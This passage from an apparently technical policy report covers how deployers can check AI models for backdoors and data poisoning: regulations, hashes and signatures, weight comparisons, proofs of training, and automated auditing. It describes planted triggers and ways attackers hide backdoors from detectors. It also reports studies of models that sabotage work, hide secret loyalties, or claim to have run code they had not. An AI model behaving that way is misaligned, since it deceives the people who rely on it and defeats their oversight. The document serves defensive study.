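The Code treats hidden behaviour mainly as something a model might develop by itself. Signatories must consider whether a model could deceive people or evade their oversight, and allow for the possibility that it deliberately does badly in tests. Before release, they must also send the AI Office a report describing how they intend the model to behave, including the subjects on which it should refuse to help. An official who noticed unexplained refusals like those of DeepSeek-R1 could check them against this report. The public may see only a summary, and a planted trigger would not appear in either version unless the developer knew about it.

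### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, deals with poisoning more directly. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned, lists data poisoning, backdoors and model tampering first among the threats. In April 2025, the European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*. In December it published a full European standard, EN 304 223, with largely the same provisions. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the UK government planned to update its code to match.

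The standard by ETSI (2025) counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so it covers the firm that fine-tuned the coding model. The company that wants to use the model is a "system operator" and has several duties of its own:

- If the model is poorly documented, the company must justify its choice in writing, assess the risk, add protective controls and share this documentation with its users.
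- It must repeat evaluations of any released model it plans to use, and test the whole system before deployment. It should use independent security testers.
- It must give the system only the permissions on other systems that the work requires.
- It must log what the system and its users do, and should examine the logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour that poisoned data might have caused.

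Developers must publish hashes of the model components they share. They must also record where they got public training data because, according to the standard, anyone who discovers poisoned data will probably do so after training, "if at all". The record should include the web address and the collection time, so that a developer can later check whether a reported attack affected its data. Developers should also log changes to the system prompt, for which the G7 elements have no specific entry.

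The provisions never mention backdoors by name. One requires developers to manage the risks of models with "superfluous functionalities", but these are functions that the developer knows about and the customer doesn't need, rather than hidden ones. The example given is a model that can process several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that needs only one.

Nobody routinely checks whether a company follows the standard. Sotiropoulos left verification out of the guide because standards bodies handle it separately. The draft version, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), refers readers to a companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026 according to techUK. According to the standard, some of its provisions are less applicable to open-source models, and a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even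 with controls in place. The standard is not one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, so a system that follows it is not presumed to comply with the Act. A customer can still make it binding by writing it into a contract.

### Software bills of materials

The American agency CISA and 17 partner agencies from around the world updated their minimum elements for a software bill of materials on 29 July 2026. The update creates no new legal requirements and adds no elements specifically for AI, but the agencies ask authors to state whether a missing entry is unknown to them or being withheld. The same rule would suit the coding model's record, because a supplier that refuses to name its datasets poses a different problem from one that has lost track of them.

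The baseline allows authors to leave out files that are not code. A weights file is data, so an author could arguably list every library around a model and omit the file that determines its behaviour. CISA and its partners also treat checks of accuracy and completeness as outside the document's scope, but suggest tools that analyse finished programs to find unlisted components. These tools may find a missing library, but they won't detect behaviour a model has learned.

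The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. Its main obligations apply from December 2027.

### Official testing in the United States and rules in China

The US government tests foreign models itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to examine AI systems from rival countries for security flaws, including possible backdoors. CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models about two months later. Agents based on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

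These weaknesses show how easily an outsider can misuse the model, which is serious for an agent with terminal access, but they are not backdoors. The published evaluation did not report a search for secret triggers, so the lack of a reported backdoor is not evidence that there is none.

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, lists poisoned training data and backdoors maliciously inserted into development tools among its risks. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. The framework is guidance and does not give customers a right to documents. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are binding. They require providers of services to the Chinese public to explain the source, size and type of their training data during regulatory inspections. A company that only uses a coding model internally is generally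 outside these rules.

### The requirements compared

| Instrument | Who documents what | Who may see it | Who checks | Poisoning or backdoors named | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider: design, data, tests, security measures | Authorities; customers get instructions for use | Usually the provider itself; outside assessors in some cases | Data and model poisoning | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
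| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer: training, data, capabilities; many open-source models exempt | AI Office; a shorter set for companies building on the model | AI Office, on its own initiative | Neither | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories: documentation form; safety reports for the most advanced models | As above; sometimes a public summary | AI Office | Tampering with training data, in an appendix | Voluntary, since July 2025 |
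| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers: data sources, hashes, limits; operators: risk assessments | Operators and users, in part | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it | Poisoning in the standard; both in the UK guide | Voluntary; standard dates from December 2025 |
| US-led minimum elements | Author of the bill of materials: software components | Whoever receives it | Outside its scope | Neither | Voluntary, since July 2026 |
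| US testing of foreign models | CAISI writes up its own tests | The public, where CAISI publishes | CAISI | Backdoors, in the Action Plan | Since July 2025 |
| China's framework | No binding duty to document | No right of access | No one under the framework itself | Both | Guidance; version 2.0 dates from September 2025 |

### Description or proof of absence

None of these instruments requires evidence that a model has no undeclared functions. They call for a description of what the developer built, and some also call for tests or protective measures. Article 15 of the AI Act goes furthest among the binding rules because providers must address data poisoning and show the authorities how they did so. A provider could satisfy the authorities with a sensible procedure for choosing datasets and base models, even if that procedure had missed a backdoor.

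The Russian certification scheme requires a search for undeclared functions, but it depends on readable source code, so a regulator could not simply extend it to large models. A more realistic rule would require developers to show which files they examined, what tests they ran, which kinds of backdoor those tests can find, and how often the tests miss one. The ETSI standard's requirement to repeat evaluations comes closest to this, but the standard does not specify any test for hidden functions.

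### The case for stricter duties and the case against

Supporters of stricter duties can point out that the open-source exemption covers many of the models that strangers modify and republish, and that few fine-tunes trigger any duty. Where the rules do apply, developers mostly describe and assess their own work. A general duty to document would also make gaps in a supplier's documents a stronger warning sign, since honest suppliers would have to fill them.

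Cost is the most common objection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate does not include a search for backdoors, which would need scarce specialists. A large laboratory could easily afford this, but a three-person firm that gives away its fine-tunes might stop publishing them.

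Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because officials who receive documents under the AI Act must keep them confidential, and a private contract can bind an auditor in the same way. The objection is stronger when thousands of customers want the same information, because one of them will probably leak it.

The risk of false assurance is harder to answer. A company that sees an official certificate may skip its own tests or give an agent too much access. Any certificate issued now would also rest on unreliable methods. Even the detector that Zeng and colleagues built for one known type of edit missed some altered models and wrongly flagged some clean ones. A law requiring models to pass such a test would officially approve some backdoored models and keep some honest suppliers off the market.

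This objection applies more to certificates that a model has no hidden functionality than to a duty to disclose. Lawmakers could require anyone who supplies a model commercially to identify the base model, publish hashes, describe the fine-tuning data and report what searches they carried out, including those that found nothing. Most of this would cost little for a firm that keeps proper records. The people behind anonymous accounts like Mir2k would have no reason to obey such a law, so the sites that distribute models would have to enforce any rule against them.

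## Checking the record against the model

Even when a law, a contract or a hub's rules lead a supplier to fill in the record, the entries are only the supplier's claims. The deployer can check some of them against the files it has received. It can be almost certain that these are the files the supplier published, and it can often confirm that the model was derived from the declared base model. Claims about how the supplier trained the model are much harder to check.

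### What a hash proves

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. In the running example, the auditor computes the hash of every file in the download and compares the results with the list in the record. If they all match, the company has exact copies of the files used to make the list.

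The auditor should also look for files that are not on the list. Suppose the record lists five files, but the download also contains a Python program. All five hashes may match, but the program could still run when the company loads the model, as in the fake Llama model that JFrog found.

A match is only as trustworthy as the source of the list of hashes. Someone who takes over the supplier's account on a model hub can replace both the model and the published hashes. The company should therefore get the list another way, for instance as an annex to the contract, or rely on a digital signature.

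### What a signature proves

A signer has two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a procedure with four main steps:

1. The supplier computes a hash of every file and collects the hashes in a list, the manifest.
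2. It signs the manifest with its private key and publishes the signature alongside the model.
3. The deployer decides whether it trusts the signer, then checks the signature with the public key.
4. The deployer computes the hashes of its own copies and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch means that the check has failed.

CoSAI advises deployers to check a model's files both after the download and just before the software loads them, because somebody could alter them in between. Checking takes time for the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing the hashes on graphics chips and arranging them in a tree, so that after a small change the software only has to rehash the changed parts.

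A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact set of files. That person may be dishonest or may have stolen the key. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces the risk of key theft by issuing certificates that expire soon after use.

Hashes and signatures cannot reveal a backdoor that was in the model before signing, because they are computed from the weights as a string of bits. Fogel and colleagues pointed out this limit in their signed list. The operator of the Mir2k account could have signed its malicious models, and every check would have passed. An insider at an honest supplier could also alter the weights after training and before signing, which is why CoSAI recommends signing once when training ends and again at publication.

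CoSAI goes too far when it says signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a signed model turns out to have a backdoor, the signature is good evidence that the producer released it with the backdoor.

### How far signing has spread

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing AI models on April 4, 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June it published the underlying format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). One signature can cover weights, configuration files and datasets together, in any file format (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Contributors came from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies.

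The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer this. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature does not cover the period between training and signing that worries CoSAI. One of the document's illustrations shows a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check signatures in the catalogue with NVIDIA's certificate. This confirms that NVIDIA published a model, but for Llama, users have to trust NVIDIA that Meta released the same model.

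Google (2025) announced plans to build the tool into the upload process of model hubs and to extend signing to datasets. If the tool were built in, small suppliers would get signatures with almost no effort. For now, the company in the running example may well have to ask its supplier to sign.

### Following the chain

The coding model exists in at least three versions: the laboratory's base model, the supplier's fine-tune and the compressed file that the company runs. In a complete chain, each party signs a statement containing the hash of what it started from and the hash of what it produced. With hashes shortened to two characters, the chain might look like this:

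- The laboratory signs that it released A1.
- The supplier signs that it fine-tuned A1 and produced B7.
- Whoever compressed the model signs that they started from B7 and produced C4.

The company's file must then have the hash C4. If the last statement starts from B6, somebody compressed a different version from the one the supplier documented. CoSAI treats chains like this as the second of three levels of maturity. The first is a signature on a single model, and the third adds signed claims about training that software can check against the company's rules. Bills of materials usually lack such a chain. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without any cryptographic check.

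A signed statement can be false. Whoever compressed B7 into C4 could add a backdoor to C4 and still sign a statement that C4 is just a compressed version of B7. The auditor can check this only by repeating the compression with the original settings and seeing whether it produces the same file.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information to recreate its compressed file exactly. They all left out the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, for which the GGUF format has no field. Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files of the most popular type from the published information alone. After they worked out a compiler setting and, for some models, how strongly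 to compress each part, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. The result across the 198 repositories is therefore mainly due to poor record-keeping.

Reproducing the compressed model exactly would expose tampering by whoever compressed it, but not a full-precision model designed to misbehave after honest compression, like those by Egashira and colleagues. The company can prevent the tampering by compressing the signed model itself, but that wouldn't protect it against a model designed this way.

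### Comparing the weights with the base

An auditor can seldom repeat the fine-tuning as easily as the compression. It can, however, subtract the declared base model's weights from those it received:

ΔW = W_received − W_base

Before looking for tampering, the auditor should check whether the model comes from the base model named in its record. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test that measures how similar two models' weights are, then repeats the measurement on many simulated copies that would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. The test still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion tokens. Its simpler version can fail if someone rearranges the model's neurons, which reorders the weights without changing what the model does. When the weights are unavailable, an auditor can compare outputs instead. *Model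 Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models.

The next step is to look at how the changes are distributed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, whereas a planted edit may change a few by a lot. Zeng and colleagues, who developed the Lazarus attack, therefore recommend comparing every model with its declared base. In the invented example below, one part of the coding model has 10,000 weights, and the overall size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual weights.

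| What happened to the base model | Weights changed | Largest change | Overall size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Direct edit only | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Clean fine-tuning, then a direct edit | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Clean fine-tuning and the direct edit change the weights by the same overall amount, so an auditor looking only at the total would miss the edit. The largest single change reveals the edit, even when the supplier has also fine-tuned the model, because four weights have moved 50 times as far as the rest. Changes from real fine-tuning are less even, so the auditor would compare whole neurons and use clean fine-tunes of the same base model to learn which changes are normal.

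The company would have to do this with the full-precision files. If compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, it can move a weight by up to 0.05, five times as much as the fine-tuning did. The edit of 0.50 would still be visible in a compressed file, but most of the fine-tuning would not.

In the last row, the poisoned data leaves no outliers. This is how Syros and colleagues planted their backdoor, so the auditor also needs a way to find out what the many small changes do.

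### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Three studies from November 2026 attempted this. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) is the closest to the running example. It assumes a team that trusts a base model, receives a version fine-tuned for writing code, and has a short brief describing what the fine-tuning should have changed. In the backdoored versions, a trigger made the generated code send its web requests to a different address. A program produced a one-page list of the words that the weight changes affected most. A language model then read the list and the brief, and judged whether the fine-tuning had done anything relevant to security that the brief did not cover.

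The method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said the new address was intended, it flagged only one of the 47. This comes close to a direct check of a document against a model. But the models were tiny, with 270 million weights, and the method never detected a backdoor that changed only one character of the address. It also failed on all 48 backdoored models that were fine-tuned with LoRA, a common type of adapter.

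A method that takes less compute did at least as well. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned one on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that had become more likely. Given this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 with adapters. The tasks did not need to contain the trigger, because the poisoned training had also slightly changed the probabilities on ordinary inputs.

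An attacker can remove those traces. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several detection methods on backdoored versions of a model with 4 billion weights. When fine-tuning penalised the model for departing from the base model on clean inputs, comparisons of outputs and internal activity largely failed. The best weight comparison still ranked a word that revealed the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, rearranging the neurons or training only certain layers hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, though not from the other methods. An auditor should therefore compare both weights and outputs, although an attacker might combine these techniques to evade both comparisons. The ranking also makes the task look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which word to look for.

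In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for the trigger instead of the payload. The method scores each word fragment in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes act on it. The raw scores were nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Once Khilar measured each score against a handful of clean fine-tunes, the top-ranked fragment belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it by penalising the score during training, without weakening the backdoor.

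Nobody has shown that any of these methods works on a model as large as the ones companies use for serious coding. Khilar cites earlier work in which a detector perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones at 1.5 billion weights but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion.

### When the comparison fails

The auditor needs a trustworthy copy of the base model. If the supplier won't name the base, or the laboratory never published it, the auditor has no base weights to subtract and can only look for weights that seem odd in themselves, as the detector by Zeng and colleagues does.

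Heavy retraining can also hide an edit. If it moves typical weights by 0.3 instead of 0.01, a planted change of 0.5 no longer stands out, so a clean result gives the deployer less assurance that nothing was planted. Large changes are not evidence of dishonesty, since a supplier may have good reasons for retraining a model heavily.

Finally, the base model may already contain the backdoor, and a comparison with the base can only show changes made after the laboratory released it. If an attacker set one of the base model's weights to 0.50 before release and the supplier left that weight alone, the difference is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

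### Checking claims about data

The deployer depends on the supplier's records to know what happened during training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep auditable records of the data they used and its sources, and filter out poisoned data. The supplier can hash and sign its dataset, which prevents it from later substituting a cleaner version without detection. The signature doesn't show that the supplier trained on that dataset, or that it used no other data.

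An auditor that receives the real data can screen it. Simple filters search for odd strings, unexpected web addresses or repeated phrases. A language model can judge each example. Other methods feed the examples to a model and look for a group that produces unusual internal activity.

The smaller the share of poisoned examples, the more an auditor has to read to find one. At the 25% setting in the experiment by Syros and colleagues, about 600 of the 3,000 examples were poisoned, or a fifth of the total. A random sample of 20 would miss all of them only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the data, so a random sample of 10,000 documents would have less than a 2% chance of containing one. Sampling is therefore a useful way to check a supplier's fine-tuning set, but it is almost no help with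 web text.

An auditor who has the training data must still recognise the poisoned examples in it. Banerjee and Aarne describe the Phantom Transfer attack, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also cite research in which a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from its training data, although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared there. Passing a screening is therefore weak evidence that a skilled attacker has not planted a backdoor, and it is no evidence if the supplier left the poisoned examples out of the files it provided.

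### Repeating the training

To check whether the supplier omitted any training data from the record, the auditor could retrain the base model on the declared data and compare the weights. Even if the supplier declared everything, the weights will usually differ slightly, because computers round after each operation and different hardware adds numbers in a different order. For example, with four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. These differences accumulate over billions of operations.

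Developers can prevent this by fixing the order of every operation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a training run that anyone can check step by step on ordinary processors and graphics cards. The release includes all the pretraining data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and repeating a step gives exactly the same bits. The most important calculations ran several times slower than usual, though this slowdown may shrink. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how engineers made a finished model's answers exactly repeatable and then extended the method to training by reinforcement learning. The finished model lost about 62% of its speed at first and later about 34%.

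An auditor may be able to check a small fine-tune without reproducing it exactly. The auditor can repeat the declared training several times, measure how much the resulting models' weights differ from one another, and see whether the supplier's model differs from them by much more. If the supplier provides the data and settings, this is probably the strongest practical check of its training record. It could still miss a small amount of poisoned data that shifts the weights by less than the normal variation between runs.

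### Proofs of training

Repeating a laboratory's whole training run would cost as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a cheaper way. They define a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer can convince an auditor that particular data produced particular weights. The developer hands over the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints, and the auditor does the following:

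1. It checks that the developer derived the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one example would change the whole order, so the developer can't invent a convenient dataset afterwards.
2. It measures how well each checkpoint has memorised samples of the data. A model briefly does better on examples that it has just seen, so memorisation should peak at the checkpoint right after them.
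3. It looks for unusually large jumps in the weights between checkpoints.
4. It repeats the training for suspicious stretches and a few random ones.

The memorisation measure for an example d is the model's average loss on unseen data minus its loss on d. Using samples of 1% of the data, the new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting the repeated stretches. In experiments with GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, the checks detected transcripts that joined two different runs or contained made-up checkpoints.

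Undeclared extra data is harder to catch, because the auditor cannot test for memorisation of examples it has never seen. Repeating the affected stretch of training revealed the added data, even when it made up only 5% of that stretch and came from a different source. But the GPT-2 run had 18 stretches. If the developer cheated in one of them and left no visible jump, an auditor who repeated three at random would have a one in six chance of choosing it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, because these may need only a little data or a small change to the weights.

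*PoTS* (Proof-of-Training-Steps; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) specifically targets backdoors. The auditor follows the training as it happens. After each step, the auditor uses the declared data to repeat the update for only the last layer or layers, then measures the distance between the resulting weights and the trainer's. A distance above a threshold set from honest runs means that the trainer did not perform the declared update.

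The team tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In most of them, checking only the last layer revealed undeclared poison when it made up about 10% of the examples in a step. In Llama 3.2, the poison had to reach 50% unless the auditor checked more layers. The check was at best three times as fast as the training step, so an auditor who followed every step would need at least a third of the training time. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the check works poorly with LoRA adapters and becomes less reliable when it covers several steps at once. Seddik and colleagues tested only small fine-tunes. The company in the running example would have had to arrange the audit before its supplier began training.

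A supplier that wants to keep its data secret could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs of a single property of the result. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a system that proves every step of training for small adapters. Each step took about 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours, but a laptop could verify the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves how well the finished model performs on chosen inputs. Its proofs took 41 to 59 seconds to produce, regardless of training length, and less than half a second to verify. However, a backdoored model would pass if none of the chosen inputs contained the trigger.

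Even a perfect proof of every step would show only that the supplier trained the model as declared. If the declared data contained poisoned examples that neither the supplier nor the auditor had recognised, the proof would be valid but the model would still have a backdoor.

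## Testing a model's behaviour for hidden functions

A proof of how the supplier trained a model does not establish how the model will behave, so the auditor also has to test it. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It can confirm that declared functions work and often finds accidental hidden functions, but it rarely finds a backdoor unless the auditor already has some idea of the trigger or the payload.

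### Declared functions first

The auditor can draw a first list of tests from the supplier's record. For the coding agent, the auditor can run a sample of the declared tasks, try the subjects on which the supplier says the model refuses or does badly, and check the reported scores on the files the company will run. A lower score doesn't prove tampering, but the poisoned models that Syros and colleagues made initially lost several points on a standard set of programming problems.

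The declared limits on files and network addresses are even more useful, because any breach counts as a failure. To test them, the auditor runs the agent on an isolated machine, leaves fake access keys there, and has separate software log every command, file access and network connection. The agent fails if it tries to read the keys or reach an undeclared address, even if its written answer looks innocent.

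### What a given number of tests can cover

Searching for undeclared functions is harder because the auditor does not know which input to try. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens in a row, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible triggers. At a million tests a day, trying them all would take 125 million days, or about 340,000 years. A prompt of 100,000 tokens contains almost 100,000 three-token sequences, so testing many candidates in each prompt could cut the search to about three and a half years. But each test would need much more computation, and the trigger would have to work even when surrounded by nonsense. Searching for a four-token trigger would take 50,000 times as long.

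Auditors therefore test a sample. If each of *n* independent tests has the same chance *p* of failing, the probability that none fails is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.03%, but an agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a day at just under this rate would still fail about twice a week.

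The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. A failure rate is an average over inputs:

p = Σ_x P(x) f(x)

Here P(x) is how often input x occurs and f(x) is the probability that the model misbehaves on it. The tests estimate *p* for the tester's choice of P. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it at will, which concentrates P on that one input. If the backdoor works 98% of the time, the failure rate on that input is 98%, and 10,000 clean tests are consistent with this. Cryptographers have proved that no practical black-box test can find some specially built backdoors.

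A related limit applies to harms that involve no attacker. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that for any maximum number of independent tests, there is a rate of harm below which a run without failures is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For example, a model that misbehaves on one input in ten million will pass 10,000 tests 99.9% of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes it from a perfectly safe model. The limit depends on what the tester counts as a failure. A stricter judge that also counts borderline responses raises the measured rate and may make a rare problem detectable. This is a reason to record the coding agent's attempts to read a key file as well as successful thefts.

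*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a limited test is to produce a particular bad behaviour, then uses the queries with the highest estimates to predict what will happen with many more. The method assumes that only the number of queries changes between testing and use. That may be reasonable for accidental faults, but an attacker has every reason to make it false.

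### Choosing the conditions

Most attackers would probably want a trigger that can occur without their typing it. The malicious templates on Hugging Face activated on the phrase "What is", and the most effective trigger in the experiment by Hu and colleagues was a file path containing a company's name. An auditor who starts from plausible triggers has far fewer to try than one who starts from the model's whole vocabulary.

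| Condition to vary | Hidden function it might expose | Test for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A backdoor that stays inactive until after the purchase | Set the isolated machine's clock forward by months and years |
| Names | A payload aimed at one company, or weaker code for some customers | Repeat tasks with the company's own names, its customers' names and invented ones |
| Machine | A backdoor that activates on live systems but not on test machines | Copy the live server names, accounts and type of chip |
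| Text the agent reads | A trigger in a file, web page or command output | Use real repositories and logs, with the secrets removed |
| Length of session | Behaviour that appears only after many exchanges | Let some sessions run as long as a working day |

One useful test is to run the same task with and without one detail, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1. Measuring a gradual effect, such as weaker code, takes hundreds of runs per detail, but one run is enough if the agent sends a key to a stranger.

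Triggers can also combine conditions, and a plan that changes one condition at a time will miss such triggers. Testing every combination of 12 dates, 40 names and 5 machines on 50 tasks would take 120,000 runs. But 480 settings can include every pair of date, name and machine, so with five tasks each the auditor needs only 2,400 runs. Most three-way combinations, and most combinations with particular tasks, would remain untested.

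### Automated auditing agents

Anthropic argues that a model's possible behaviours are far too numerous and complex for researchers to test by hand. Its open-source tool Petri, released in October 2025, uses other AI models to do the testing. One follows a short instruction, plays the user and simulates the environment, including files and the results of commands. Another scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version that adds 70 scenarios and includes measures to make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

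Automated searches have been good at finding behaviour that nobody planted. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claimed to have run code it had not run, which would matter greatly in a coding agent. Some patterns appeared in only 1% of responses to the relevant prompt, so an auditor would have to repeat that prompt about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. One of the two search methods needed access to the models' internals, so the results depend partly on white-box access.

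The searches also required someone to decide what to look for. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for each type of behaviour and had people correct it over several rounds. An early guide for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a match.

Hidden behaviour is harder to find when a model has been trained to conceal it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. An auditing agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings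 for the target to continue.

Most of that gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour, on which the tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. The gain largely disappeared for models that were trained on examples of the behaviour and had the stronger concealment training. The supplier in the running example would train on examples, so the lower figures are more relevant. The benchmark is also easier than a search for a backdoor in one respect, because some of its behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation.

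Giving the agent summaries of Petri conversations lowered its overall success slightly, to 30.9%, but changed what it found. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to this narrow focus. A company that runs such a tool with its default settings is testing for behaviours that concerned the tool's developers, which may not be the ones that concern the company.

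The summary of an automated audit may omit evidence that the audit itself produced. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, without training them to avoid detection. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran the auditing agent Petri, which produced about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor who read some of the worst-scoring ones identified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The other two openly committed sabotage in individual conversations and even stated their goal, but these conversations were obscured by thousands of others with milder misbehaviour. Because a backdoor that fires once in 2,100 sessions barely changes an average, the coding agent's auditor should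 set an alarm on each forbidden action and read the worst sessions in full.

A further weakness of testing is that invented settings can look unrealistic. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested this by showing a judge model pairs of coding sessions, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was real. The judge mistook the audit for the real session in 4.6% of comparisons when Petri had invented everything, and in 32.8% when Petri was given real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The model under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on its tasks about equally often either way, so realism does not always change the result. But real material is still useful when testing for a backdoor because it may contain the trigger, so the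 company should use its own code and prompts.

### How much the auditor's knowledge matters

The clearest evidence on this comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, in which Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger varied what the auditors knew. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined to commit them. In such conversations, all three models did this about 70% of the time.

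The auditing methods came from an earlier blind auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They included asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Every figure below is based on 150 responses, 30 for each of five methods.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
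| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
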